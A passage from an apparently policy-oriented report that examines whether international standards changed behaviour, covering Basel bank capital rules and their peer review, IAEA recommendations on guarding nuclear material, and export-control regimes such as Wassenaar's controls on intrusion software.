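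Even the studies of formal minimums leave room for doubt, because none had a comparison group of similar, unregulated banks. A weak bank has reasons to rebuild its capital even without a regulator, because its lenders will worry. Weak banks may also cluster in regions with weak economies, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the rule from that of a recession. Jackson and colleagues conclude that firm standards probably led weakly capitalised banks to hold more capital, at least at first, but that the evidence for the average bank is much less clear.

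A minimum standard that changes only weak banks' behavior may still achieve most of its purpose, because those banks are the most likely to fail.

### Higher ratios without more capital

A bank can also raise its capital ratio without becoming any safer. Under the 1988 weights, a loan to a company with the best possible credit rating required as much capital as a loan to a heavily indebted start-up. Because the start-up paid more interest, banks had a reason to prefer risky borrowers within each category. Jackson and colleagues thought this a plausible danger, but found too little research to say how often banks acted on the incentive.

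There is better evidence that banks moved loans off their books. A bank could bundle its safest loans into securities and sell them to investors, often keeping some of the risk in a form that needed less capital. By March 1998 the ten largest American bank holding companies had about $200 billion of these securities outstanding, not counting mortgages, equal on average to more than a quarter of their risk-weighted loans. Banks also had other reasons to do this. But the loans they kept were riskier on average, and Jackson and colleagues warned in 1999 that for some banks this was starting to make the reported capital ratios less meaningful.

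The Committee tried to fix the crude weights with Basel II, a framework it agreed in 2004. Basel II allowed large banks, with their supervisors' approval, to use their own models to estimate the risk of their loans. This made the weights more precise, but it also gave banks some control over their own capital requirements.

Suppose the bank from the earlier example, with 10 of capital and risk-weighted assets of 125, uses an internal model that cuts the weight on corporate loans from 100 per cent to 60. Its risk-weighted assets fall to 60 + 25 = 85, and its ratio rises from 8 per cent to 11.8, although it has neither raised capital nor made safer loans. It could now lend another 67 to companies, which would bring its risk-weighted assets back to 125, and still meet the 8 per cent minimum. The extra lending does no harm if the model is right that corporate loans are less risky than the standard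 weight implied, but if the model is wrong, the bank still meets the minimum while being more fragile than before.

In 2013 the Committee tested how much banks' models disagreed. In one exercise, 32 large banks estimated the risk of the same governments, banks and companies. They mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky they were. These differences would move a capital ratio of 10 per cent by less than one percentage point for most banks, and by as much as two points in either direction for the outliers. In another exercise, the Committee gave banks the same hypothetical trading portfolio, and the capital they would need for it ranged from about €13 million to €34 million.

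Some disagreement between models is normal because governments and large companies rarely default, so banks have little data on such defaults. The exercises therefore show that ratios from different banks are hard to compare, but not that banks were gaming the rules.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2016) tests for gaming using German data on individual loans. German banks moved to the model-based approach gradually after 2007, so a bank had some loans under its own models and others under the standard weights at the same time. Actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than the banks had predicted for loans under the models, but there was no such gap for loans still under the standard weights. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they had understated, which suggests they knew those loans were riskier. Large banks,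 which could afford the models, saved capital and expanded their lending at the expense of smaller ones.

The study covers one country and a period that includes a financial crisis, when most forecasts were too optimistic. But the crisis hit both groups of loans, so it can't easily explain why only one group had the gap. The interest rates are the most telling detail, because a bank that had honestly misjudged a borrower would have had no reason to charge that borrower more.

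The Committee later put limits on the models. The final part of Basel III, the framework it drew up after the 2008 crisis, sets an *output floor*, which stops a bank's risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5 per cent of what the standard weights would give. If the standard weights in the example give 125, the floor is 90.6, so the bank's ratio can reach 11 per cent but not 11.8. Basel III also added a leverage ratio, which compares capital with total exposures, without risk weights. For the example bank that is 10/190, or 5.3 per cent, whichever model it uses.

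### Peer review of the rules

The Committee can set minimum standards, but national legislatures or regulators have to write them into law. For more than twenty years, the Committee had no regular way of checking whether they did so faithfully. In 2012 it set up the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP), which checks whether members have adopted the standards on time and whether their versions match the original.

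The Committee tracks the timing of adoption on a public dashboard, which uses colours to show how far each member has got in putting each standard into its own rules. The dashboard relies on members' own reports.

The Committee has experts from other members check the content of each country's rules. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) describes a process that takes about a year and starts with the country under review assessing itself. A senior official from another member then leads a team, typically of six for the rules on risk-weighted assets, with nobody from the country under review. Two experts cover each part of the rules. One lists every place where the national text might fall short of the Basel text, and the other removes from that list any differences that are only a matter of wording.

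The team next tries to work out how much each remaining gap matters. It asks for data from a sample of banks that normally hold at least 60 per cent of the country's banking assets, and calculates how much the gap changes their ratios. It discusses the findings with the national authorities, and often with banks, before proposing a grade for each part of the rules and an overall grade.

| Grade | What the gaps add up to |
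|---|---|
| Compliant | No effect on financial stability or fair competition between banks |
| Largely compliant | A limited effect |
| Partially non-compliant (until 2025, "materially non-compliant") | A significant effect |
| Non-compliant | A severe effect, or the country has not adopted the standard |

The country sees the draft report before anyone outside does. If the country changes its rules before a cut-off date, usually two to three months before publication, the team takes the changes into account and lists them in the report. This gives a government a strong reason to fix what it can quickly. The Committee said in 2014 that many of the countries it had assessed had already amended their rules because of the findings.

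A second team of three or four people then checks the report, and the full Committee approves it. The country under review can comment at the Committee's meeting but has no part in the decision. The Committee publishes the report with the country's response and puts any disagreement among its members in a footnote.

RCAP reviewers compare a country's rules with the Basel standards. Under the handbook, they are not expected to check what banks do once the rules match. The IMF and the World Bank assess the quality of supervision separately. A country whose banks all underestimated their risks could therefore get the top grade, as long as its rules matched the standards. RCAP is good at finding differences between rules, but it was not designed to find the problem shown in the German evidence.

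### The 2014 grades

In December 2014 the Basel Committee published its reviews of the EU and the United States on the same day. *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* (2014) gave the EU the second-lowest grade, and *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the United States* (2014) gave the US the second-highest.

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | Materially non-compliant | Largely compliant |
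| Parts of the rules graded | 14 | 13 |
| Compliant | 8 | 7 |
| Largely compliant | 4 | 4 |
| Materially non-compliant | 1 (internal models for credit risk) | 2 (securitisation; standard approach to market risk) |
| Non-compliant | 1 (counterparty risk on derivatives) | None |

The EU fully complied with more parts of the Basel standards than the US did, but a few serious gaps gave it a worse overall grade. One gap was a deliberate exemption of certain derivatives from the Basel III requirement that banks hold capital in case the other party to a contract becomes less creditworthy and the contract loses value. The EU also treated loans to small businesses, companies and governments more leniently than the Basel text allowed.

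Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, pointed out in *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* that every other jurisdiction reviewed by then had received a better result, and argued that fuller compliance was in the EU's long-term interest. It thought the European Central Bank could make some improvements by itself. But Fitch, a credit rating agency, noted in The Global Treasurer's *EU Could Struggle with Full Basel Compliance, says Fitch* (2014) that removing all the main gaps meant changing EU legislation.

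The EU and the United States both sent the Committee follow-up reports every year from 2016 to 2019. But the EU kept its exemption for derivatives, even when it rewrote its capital rules in 2024. The Committee's only sanction is the grade. It can publish the gap and review it again later. If a country does not intend to close the gap, the Committee normally follows up only by recalculating how much it matters.

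Peer review seems to have led governments to close gaps that they had left by accident or did not care much about, but it did little about gaps that they had chosen to leave and were willing to defend. In terms of the adoption condition, RCAP makes it nearly certain that others will notice a departure from the standards, but a government often loses less from being noticed than it would from complying.

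American banks had a different complaint. In *Modernizing the Basel Committee's RCAP*, written for the American Bankers Association, Carney (2025) says that the reviews reward countries for copying the text and ignore how much capital their rules require. Carney's example is securitisation, where Basel's approach relied partly on credit ratings. An American law passed after the financial crisis forbids regulators to rely on them, so US regulators used a formula instead. The reviewers marked the formula down, although by the regulators' own analysis it led on average to higher capital requirements than Basel's approach.

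The handbook partly meets this objection. It tells reviewers to put substance before wording and to ask whether a difference in the text would lead to a different outcome. But it does not let strict rules in one area make up for lax rules in another, which is the association's main request.

The Basel standards are minimums for particular risks, so there is good reason not to let a country offset a gap in one place with strictness in another. Reviewers would have to decide how much strictness made up for a given gap, and every government would claim that its own mixture was stricter overall. A bank that holds a lot of capital against its mortgages can still fail because of its derivatives. Carney also writes that reform of RCAP would matter much less if American regulators removed the rules that go beyond Basel, as the association wants. The extra strictness that reviewers are supposed to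 credit would then disappear.

Carney is more convincing when he says that what matters in the end is how much capital banks hold against their risks. But measuring that would require RCAP to assess banks, and so far it has mostly assessed rules.

### The final Basel III standards

The last part of Basel III was the hardest to get into national law. The Committee published it between 2017 and 2020. It includes the output floor and new rules for credit, market and operational risk. Members had agreed to apply it from 1 January 2023, with five years to phase in some elements.

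The Basel Committee reports that by 30 September 2026, nearly four years after that date, three quarters of its members had published all the rules. Only 47 per cent had finished putting them into effect. (These figures leave out Russia, which has not updated its information since 2021.) Progress varied a lot between the parts:

| Standard | Share of members where it was in force, September 2026 |
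|---|---|
| Credit risk, operational risk and the output floor | About 85% |
| Changes in the creditworthiness of derivatives counterparties | Nearly 70% |
| Market risk | More than 40% |

The Committee expects the work to be almost complete in the first half of 2027. Nearly all members have announced that their banks must apply the standards by April 2027.

The United States was among the members that delayed implementation. Its regulators proposed their version in July 2023, after the deadline had passed. The proposal would have raised capital requirements for the largest banks by about 16 per cent, and the banks campaigned hard against it. In September 2024 the regulators outlined a milder version, but they did not finish it before the administration changed in January 2025. They were still considering what to do in May 2025, when Carney was writing.

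The EU applied most of the Basel III package in January 2025, two years late. It postponed the market-risk part twice, first to 2026 and then to January 2027, because it did not want European trading banks to face stricter rules than their American competitors. Britain had planned to start in January 2026, but in January 2025 its regulator delayed the start by a year to wait until the American plans were clearer.

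These governments delayed the standards but did not reject them. According to *The 'ebb and flow' of transatlantic regulatory cooperation in banking*, officials in the US and EU have to balance financial stability against the competitiveness of their banks and the supply of credit to the economy. A capital rule is easier to accept when competitors face it too. The delays have been longest for the market risk rules, which matter most to banks that trade around the world.

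In 1987, two countries with the world's main financial centres adopted a common rule, and others followed because staying out would have put them at too great a disadvantage. After 2023 one of the two hesitated, and the others held back because going first would have done the same. The text had the same legal status in both periods, and the Committee had far better tools for monitoring it in the second. The difference was the conduct of the country whose market everyone else depended on.

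Peer review will probably not speed up the late members much. Under the handbook, a member that has not published all its rules on risk-weighted assets by 1 January 2028, five years after the original deadline, will get a temporary grade of non-compliant, which the Committee will remove once the member publishes them. The Committee plans to publish its full reviews of the American and EU rules in the second quarter of 2029.

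## Did IAEA recommendations change how nuclear material is guarded?

There is much less evidence on whether the IAEA's recommendations changed anything than there is for the Basel Committee's rules. Capital rules are public, so the Basel Committee can publish its reviews, but governments keep the details of how they guard plutonium secret. Most of the evidence on the IAEA's recommendations comes from American teams that visited foreign sites and from an index built on public information. It suggests that the recommendations gave governments a common standard, but that sites improved mainly when someone with leverage or money pressed for changes.

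### What the recommendations contain

The IAEA published its first recommendations on physical protection, meaning measures against theft and sabotage, in March 1972. It issued a longer version in 1975 as Information Circular 225 (INFCIRC/225). The agency has revised the text five times since, according to Lackner's *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13* (2025). The United States led the five-year effort that produced the latest revision, published in January 2011, according to *IAEA Information Circular 225 Revision 5* (2012), a fact sheet from NNSA, the nuclear security arm of the US Energy Department.

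The recommendations cover theft, sabotage and transport. A full protection system includes vaults, fences, sensors, alarms, procedures for tracking the material, trained guards and backup forces.

The IAEA recommends more protection for material that would be more useful to someone building a bomb. Category I, the strictest, starts at 2 kg of plutonium or 5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (HEU). These thresholds apply to material that has not been used as reactor fuel, because used fuel is so radioactive that a thief would struggle to handle it. Categories II and III cover less dangerous types and amounts, with lighter measures.

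The uranium threshold counts only uranium-235. Suppose a research reactor holds 6 kg of fresh uranium enriched to 90 per cent. That is 5.4 kg of uranium-235, so the site is in Category I. If the operator sends away 1 kg of the uranium, 4.5 kg of uranium-235 remain and the site drops to Category II. An operator can therefore get rid of material instead of guarding it better.

The IAEA leaves the style of regulation to each country. A regulator can prescribe particular fences and locks, or set a goal, such as defeating a certain kind of attack, and let the operator work out how. Many regulators told Lackner that their countries follow the spirit of INFCIRC/225 but not every word. This is especially common in countries with advanced nuclear industries. The flexibility makes compliance harder to judge, because it takes more expertise to decide whether an alternative is as good as a fence than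 to check that a fence is there.

### The treaty and the safeguards inspections

There is also a binding treaty, the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which opened for signature in 1980. It mainly requires countries to protect material in international transport. An amendment adopted in 2005 extended this duty to nuclear facilities and to material in domestic use and storage, but it entered into force only in 2016. NTI (2026) counts 47 countries that have not ratified the amendment.

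The amended convention is binding but sets out only general principles, so regulators use the voluntary, more detailed recommendations in INFCIRC/225 to work out what those principles mean in practice. Neither comes with a penalty. Holgate (2025), in *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities*, points out that none of the nuclear security conventions has a mechanism for holding violators to account. Countries that have ratified the amended convention do meet to review it. More than 100 countries took part in the first review conference in 2022, and the next is due in 2027.

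IAEA safeguards are separate from the agency's recommendations on physical protection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept inspectors, who check that the government has not diverted its declared nuclear material to weapons. Physical protection guards against thieves and saboteurs, and the IAEA has no right to inspect it. A country could therefore pass every safeguards inspection while leaving its plutonium poorly guarded. This difference matters for proposals to model an AI agency on the IAEA.

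### From advice to a condition of supply

The recommendations gain legal force mainly through trade. Since 1978 the Atomic Energy Act has required US nuclear cooperation agreements to include a guarantee that the partner will protect American material adequately. The United States had 27 such agreements in 2011. Before an export, it also requires the written assurance described earlier that protection will be at least comparable to INFCIRC/225.

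This gives the United States considerable influence before delivery but very little afterwards. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011), an audit for the US House of Representatives, examined all 27 agreements and found that none gave the United States a right to check how its material was protected. Most provided only for the two sides to review the protection and consult. Three agreements from before 1978 did not require adequate protection at all. The United States could demand its material back if a partner without nuclear weapons exploded a nuclear device or ended its safeguards agreement, but not if the partner guarded the material badly. It had never demanded any material back.

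Governments, including the US government, regard guarding nuclear material as a national responsibility. The agreements are also reciprocal, so a right to inspect foreign sites could let foreign inspectors into American ones. As US officials argued, partners already have a strong interest in protecting dangerous material on their own territory, but the host country bears only part of the risk because thieves could take the material abroad. GAO recommended that the government seek access rights in new agreements. The Energy Department, the State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) generally disagreed with its recommendations.

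American officials have no right of access to partners' sites, so they have used pending exports to get invited. In two cases after 2000, a partner applied for a licence for HEU and an American team then visited the site. Another team went to a site that was about to receive much more American plutonium. But fewer countries were relying on American HEU for their research reactors, so officials were losing this leverage over the most dangerous material. Requests for low-enriched uranium, which cannot be used directly in a bomb, were rising, and officials had begun using those to get invited too.

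Exporters could also jointly press their customers through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but according to Holgate, disputes between the United States and Russia have blocked progress.

### What American teams found

From 1994 to 2010, teams from several US agencies made 55 visits to foreign sites with American nuclear material. They judged that the sites met the IAEA guidelines on 27 visits and fell short on 21. The results of the other seven are unknown, because the team could not assess the site or the paperwork was missing. GAO reported that the sites met the guidelines about half the time. The share is 49 per cent if the unknown visits count as failures, 62 per cent if they count as passes, and 56 per cent if they are left out.

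These figures do not give the share of all nuclear sites that met the guidelines, because the teams did not choose sites at random. They gave priority to countries with Category I amounts of American material, sites whose stocks were about to change, and places where earlier teams had found problems. Most visits were to research reactors that used HEU. Going back to known weak sites makes the results look worse than a random sample would. But the host government had to agree to each visit, and a country waiting for an export licence had a reason to get its site ready, which makes the results look better. It is impossible to tell which effect was larger.

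The teams also missed many high-priority sites. The agencies aimed to visit every country with Category I amounts of American material at least once every five years, but GAO estimated that they met this goal for two countries and missed it for 21. The auditors identified 12 facilities that had received Category I amounts of HEU and that the teams had never visited. Sites fell short on 21 visits, and in 13 of those cases a team took five years or more to return.

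Even so, the audit is good evidence that promises were not enough. Nearly all partners had guaranteed adequate protection, yet many of the sites that Americans visited fell short of the standard. The concerns extended to high-income countries. Officials at the US National Security Council named three that might have weaknesses, and the visit records raised concerns about the same three.

The audit also contains the clearest example of guidance leading to better protection. At one site, an American team recommended perimeter fences with sensors between them, video cameras and vehicle barriers. The government then approved a new protection plan, and officials at the site said the team's visit had led to it. When GAO staff went there, they could not enter the building with the Category I material, but they saw an armed guard outside it, a 12-foot fence going up around it, and another fence with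 motion detectors around the whole complex. The timing, the officials' account and GAO's inspection all suggest that the American team's visit led to better protection.

Other visits achieved less. Staff at one site called their visit a "tour" and received no written recommendations. When a team found numerous problems at a research reactor in the early 2000s, the site supervisor objected that security was a matter of national sovereignty and that the IAEA guidelines were open to interpretation. Some countries made improvements only under American pressure and with American equipment and technical help.

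The Energy Department also ran the Global Threat Reduction Initiative, which upgraded security at reactors in ten partner countries that were not meeting the guidelines. It removed more than 1,240 kg of American HEU from 24 countries and territories. One country refused help with its security for nine years, and the problem ended only when all its HEU was gone. The United States had exported about 17,500 kg, but 12,400 kg were not eligible for return, mostly because it had no approved way of dealing with that kind of fuel. Officials considered this material adequately protected.

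In these cases the guidelines gave the Americans an agreed benchmark, which is harder to dismiss than one country's opinion. But getting a reluctant site to act on it took visits, money or a pending shipment.

Energy Department officials preferred to judge security by the number of thefts. They told GAO that nobody had stolen American nuclear material from a foreign site since the 1970s, when two rods of low-enriched fuel went missing. GAO was not persuaded, because the government did not know exactly what material was at each site. In 1993, after Congress asked for an account of exported HEU, agencies could verify the location of only 1,160 kg. Such thefts are also so rare that a poorly guarded site can go decades without one.

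### Peer review by invitation

The IAEA runs its own reviews through the International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS), which began in 1996. When a government asks for a mission, the agency sends a team of experts from other countries to compare the host's laws and sites with the IAEA recommendations. The team reports to the government in confidence, and the government decides whether to act on the advice and whether to invite a team back to check.

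The programme had completed 49 missions in about 30 countries by the end of 2010. It has now completed more than 100, over half of them after the fifth revision came out. But demand has not kept growing. The IAEA carried out only three missions in 2024, compared with five or six a year before the pandemic, according to Holgate.

Little is publicly known about what happens after a mission. The 2010 figures imply that around 19 missions went to countries that had already hosted one, so some governments found the first worth repeating. But the figures don't show how many of these repeat missions were follow-ups, or whether the hosts had fixed the problems found earlier.

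The effect would be hard to measure even with better records. A government that invites foreign experts to look for weaknesses in its security probably wants to improve it already, so comparing hosts with other countries would overstate the programme's effect. Many hosts were also getting American visits or equipment, or preparing to ratify the amended treaty. And since the reports are confidential, outsiders cannot compare a site before and after.

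The secrecy is reasonable, because a published list of weaknesses would help a thief. INPO's grades are secret too, but the people who see them can penalize a badly run plant. IPPAS gives its findings only to the host government, so in the adoption condition a mission hardly raises L, the loss from falling short. It mostly works by raising b, when it shows a willing government something useful that the government had missed.

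### The summits and the 2014 pledge

In April 2009 President Obama set the goal of securing all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. Four Nuclear Security Summits followed between 2010 and 2016, with more than 50 world leaders. At each summit the leaders agreed a joint communiqué, and countries also made their own pledges. Diplomats called a single country's pledge a "house gift" and a group's pledge a "gift basket".

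Some of these went beyond the IAEA recommendations. In one gift basket, more than 20 countries promised not to use HEU in new civilian facilities and to convert or close existing HEU reactors as soon as they could. Two of them, Nigeria and Poland, have since eliminated all their HEU. NTI notes that the fifth revision of INFCIRC/225 contains no explicit guidance on eliminating HEU, so one of the most tangible changes of the period owed little to the text. An American programme had already been removing HEU from other countries for years before the first summit.

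The pledge that dealt most directly with the recommendations came from the summit in The Hague in 2014. Thirty-five countries joined a statement sponsored by the Dutch government, which the IAEA then circulated as INFCIRC/869. According to WINS's *Strengthening Nuclear Security Implementation* (2014), from the World Institute for Nuclear Security, a training and membership body, the signatories undertook to:

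- subscribe to the IAEA's nuclear security fundamentals
- meet the intent of its recommendations
- keep improving their security
- make sure that the people responsible are demonstrably competent.

The statement also listed 14 optional actions, as NTI's *Guide for Implementation and Building Confidence* explains, and the signatories accepted voluntary peer reviews. But the *Joint Statement on Certified Training* from the 2016 Nuclear Security Summit describes the aim as meeting the intent of the guidance "at their own discretion". Each government could decide for itself what the intent was and whether it had met it. Both the guidance and the promise to follow it were voluntary, and nobody had the job of checking whether governments kept that promise.

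The IAEA's published list of original subscribers included the United States, Britain, France and Israel, but not Russia, China, India or Pakistan, which also have nuclear weapons. More countries joined later, including Jordan in 2015. Holgate finds that most of the eleven group pledges from the summits are now dormant. In the five years before mid-2025, the pledge on insider threats was the only one to gain new members.

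### The NTI Index

NTI's Nuclear Security Index, published since 2012, is the closest thing to a regular measure of national policy. The 2023 edition, *Falling Short in a Dangerous World*, scores 22 countries with at least 1 kg of weapons-usable material on how they protect it from theft. Separate rankings cover sabotage and the efforts of countries without such material.

NTI's *Restore Forward Progress on Nuclear Security* (2023) reports that the median score of the 22 countries fell for the first time in that edition, by 2.5 points. The index also scores how dangerous a country's surroundings are, and those scores worsened in 12 of the 22 countries, largely because of political instability and crime, so the fall does not mean that guards had become less careful. Eight countries had also increased their stocks of nuclear material.

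The scores for "international assurances", which cover steps that reassure other countries, such as peer review, are better evidence of how governments behave. Eleven countries scored lower on these than in 2020. Only Belarus and Britain improved, by hosting peer reviews.

In a newer edition, published in September 2026, NTI found that nuclear security had deteriorated dramatically in Russia and the United States, which together hold 79 per cent of the world's weapons-usable nuclear material. The American score fell by more than any country's ever had between two editions, mainly because the NRC had lost some of its independence. *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the NRC decided to phase out its own security inspections at reactors, inspections that Congress had ordered after the attacks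 of 11 September 2001. They included a simulated terrorist attack on every operating power reactor every three years.

The United States led the writing of the current recommendations and did more than any other country to promote them, asking others around the world to meet them. The text has not changed since 2011, but the United States now has the steepest recorded fall.

The 2026 data also show how far national rules still have to go. Among 50 countries and areas with nuclear facilities or weapons-usable material, NTI (2026) found the following:

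| Practice | Countries and areas, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Guards hold joint exercises with outside forces such as the police | 33 |
| Staff must report suspicious activity | 26 |
| These joint exercises take place every year | 21 |
| Sites must have a cybersecurity assessment every year | 12 |

Some of these gaps may come from the guidance itself. The fifth revision mentions cyber attack in only two paragraphs, and NTI considers its treatment of insiders limited. A regulator who followed it faithfully might not have required a yearly cybersecurity assessment.

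The NTI index is limited as evidence because it relies on public information, so it mostly captures laws, policies and openness. A country could score well on its rules despite having inattentive guards, or score badly because it is secretive about excellent ones. NTI also campaigns for many of the measures it scores. But the index applies one method to many countries, and governments have a chance to check the data.

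### Did progress depend on leaders' attention?

Much of what has happened since 2016 suggests that progress on nuclear security depended on the summits. Every two years, leaders had needed something to announce at one. When the summits ended, governments set up a contact group of senior officials to maintain momentum, and the IAEA continued to hold ministerial conferences. The contact group is now moribund, according to Holgate, fewer ministers came to the 2024 conference than to earlier ones, and donors are giving less to the fund that pays for most of the IAEA's security work. One country that hosted a summit has said explicitly that its focus on nuclear security is over. The Arms Control Association's *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World* also reports a marked slowdown in the 2020 and 2023 editions of the index.

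But other things changed at the same time. The pandemic disrupted international visits and shifted attention to biological risks. Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended most of its nuclear security cooperation with the United States. The two had jointly led a group of 89 countries working against nuclear terrorism. Holgate adds that some slowing was natural, because governments had already dealt with many of the risks that could be removed for good, and the remaining risks need steady work.

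Some improvements also continued without the summits. The number of countries that require joint exercises between guards and outside forces rose in the late 2010s and early 2020s and stopped rising only after 2023. NTI identifies 12 countries that have kept improving their own security and helping others.

Leaders' attention probably mattered most for work that has to continue and least for steps that only have to be taken once. Highly enriched uranium that has left a country stays out without further summits, and new research reactors now run on low-enriched uranium. The summits also helped bring the amended treaty into force, and it stays in force when leaders lose interest. Peer reviews, public reporting and contributions to the IAEA's fund depend on someone deciding each year to continue them, and these activities have declined.

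### The sixth revision

The IAEA began to consider updating INFCIRC/225 in 2019. Member states agreed to go ahead in 2024, and their experts started work in early 2025. The revision is due to cover insider threats, computer security, new technologies such as drones and AI, and how to maintain security during a crisis like the pandemic.

Every member state has to agree to the new text, which limits how ambitious it can be. Holgate reports that countries that have long resisted a larger IAEA role in security have become more aggressive, and sees the revision as a test of whether they can weaken the existing guidance. NTI wants specific additions, such as a recommendation that every country set up a programme against insider threats. Lackner prefers modest changes because countries take longer to adopt a text that asks for large ones, perhaps until the next revision is under way.

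A new revision of INFCIRC/225 does not always take effect automatically, even where the old one has legal force. Some supply agreements refer to all future revisions, but others specify a particular one. The US export rule in the current Electronic Code of Federal Regulations specifies the fifth revision. Regulators added that reference in July 2014, three and a half years after the IAEA published the revision.

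## Did export-control guidelines change what states and companies sell?

The IAEA's recommendations had the most effect when an exporter made them a condition of supply. The export-control groups are made up entirely of exporters, who agree on which goods are dangerous and how cautiously to sell them. Their lists have clearly changed national laws. Their effect on sales is harder to see, because governments publish little about individual licences, and even close allies seem to apply the same lists differently.

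### The four groups

| Group | Began | What prompted it | What it covers | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) | 1975 | India's nuclear test of 1974 | Nuclear material, reactors and related dual-use goods | 48 |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran | Ingredients and equipment for chemical and biological weapons | 42 and the EU |
| Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) | 1987 | Fear of nuclear-armed missiles | Missiles, drones and their parts | 35 |
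| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1995 | The end of the Cold War | Conventional arms and dual-use goods | 42 |

Wassenaar replaced CoCom, the committee the United States and its allies had used to keep strategic technology from the Soviet bloc. NTI recounts that CoCom's 17 members began designing a successor in November 1993 and kept their old restrictions in the meantime. They also wanted to remove obstacles to Russia's access to high technology, and Russia became a founding member of the new group.

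Each of the four groups keeps a list of goods and a set of guidelines for judging a sale. Under the MTCR guidelines, for instance, members should almost always refuse to export a complete rocket that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. The groups change their lists only by consensus, so any member can block a change. No group has inspectors or penalties. The Australia Group (2026) stresses that all participants keep sovereign control over their licensing and enforcement. Two members can therefore reach opposite decisions about selling the same listed chemical to the same buyer.

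This freedom means one country can sell what another refuses to. Suppose two countries make the same machine, and a sale would be worth 10 to either of them. If one refuses and the other sells, the first loses 10 and the buyer still gets the machine. *Beyond Economics and Security* (Pryor 2016), a doctoral dissertation on how governments apply export controls, describes this as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which all the suppliers would be safer if they all refused, but each has an economic reason to sell.

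The groups' main answer is the denial notice, which a member sends to the others when it refuses a licence. In the Australia Group, a member that then wants to approve essentially the same sale must first consult the member that refused it. Wassenaar members don't have to consult, and only have to report certain sales of this kind after approving them. In terms of the adoption condition, denial notices make other members more likely to notice a departure from the guidelines, but the resulting loss is usually no worse than an argument with an ally.

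### One item, from the list to the firm

The case of intrusion software shows each step between an agreed list and a company's conduct. Intrusion software gets past the defences of a computer or phone to take data or control the device. Police and intelligence services buy it to spy on suspects, and some governments use it against journalists and opponents. After the Arab uprisings of 2011, archives from the fallen regimes showed that Western companies had supplied those regimes with surveillance technology. Britain and France proposed controls, and all 41 Wassenaar members agreed to them in December 2013.

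The new entry covered the systems that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology needed to develop it, but not the intrusion software itself. A related entry covered equipment for monitoring internet traffic on a large scale.

Each member then had to write the entry into its own law. Japan and the EU did so in 2014 without much controversy. In the United States, this fell to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that licenses dual-use exports. Its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) proposed to require a licence for exports to every country except Canada. The rule would have covered proprietary research on software flaws and penetration-testing tools, which companies use to attack their own networks and find weak points. Applicants would have had to hand over source code on request.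 The bureau planned to refuse most exports of products that could exploit "zero-day" flaws, which are flaws the software's maker does not yet know about.

The bureau admitted that it did not know how the rule would affect industry and asked for comments, which Pryor calls an unusual step. It received almost 300. The main difficulty was that people who defend computers do much the same work as people who attack them. A researcher who reports a flaw often has to explain how to exploit it, and that explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software.

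Google said the rule would require it to request "thousands — maybe even tens of thousands" of licences, according to TechCentral.ie's *Google critical of proposed security tool export controls*. Even emails about software flaws and bug-tracking entries might have needed one. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, called the wording overbroad and vague, and thought the bureau's attempts to clarify it had not helped.

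Critics disagreed about where the fault lay. Google (2015) argued that the scope of the controls could be fixed only by changing the text at Wassenaar's next annual meeting. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2015), a civil liberties group, pointed out that Britain had implemented the same entry without affecting the reporting of software flaws, so the American drafting was at least partly to blame. The foundation and other rights groups also contributed to *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce on Implementation of 2013 Wassenaar* (Anderson, 2015), which proposed keeping the controls but narrowing them, so that they would cover the technology for developing intrusion software only when it was going to governments or was meant for military or police use.

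The British example suggests that a narrower American rule was possible under the original text. But leaving the text alone would have left every other member free to read it as broadly as the bureau had. The United States chose to go back to Wassenaar, where it negotiated in 2016 and 2017. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) lists three changes that came out of the talks:

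- The entry now refers to "command and control" of intrusion software, which describes malicious tools more precisely.
- Technology that people exchange to report a flaw or respond to a cyber attack is exempt.
- Products that only provide ordinary software updates are exempt.

The United States issued its rule in October 2021, nearly eight years after it had agreed to the entry. The rule lets companies export the listed products to most destinations without a licence. They need one to sell to government customers in a long list of countries and to many private customers in a shorter list that includes China and Russia. They also need one if they have reason to know that the buyer will use the product to break into systems without permission.

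The bureau expected the rule to produce about 170 extra licence applications a year. It found 980 shipments in existing categories in 2020, 120 of which would now need a licence, and estimated another 50 applications for the new categories. At just under half an hour per form, this comes to 84 hours of paperwork a year for the whole country, whereas Google's figure was for one company under the earlier draft. The rule removed most of the draft's paperwork, but it also covers much less. The remaining controls apply mainly to sales to governments likely to misuse the tools, which were the sales that had prompted Wassenaar to act.

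### What the rule did to a spyware company

Once a national rule is in force, a company that sells listed goods has to classify its products, check its customers and apply for licences. Larger exporters run internal compliance programmes to do this, and the Wassenaar Arrangement updated its guidelines on such programmes in December 2025. National authorities penalise violations. In the United States, the licensing agencies handle administrative enforcement and the justice and homeland security departments handle criminal cases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative*.

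The German company FinFisher shows how export controls can fail. It sold FinSpy, a program that could take full control of a phone or computer, to police and intelligence services inside and outside the EU. From 2015 it needed a licence to sell FinSpy outside the EU. Munich prosecutors described the requirement as an "existential threat" to the company, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Germany Charges Spyware Firm With Violating Dual-Use Export Controls* (2023).

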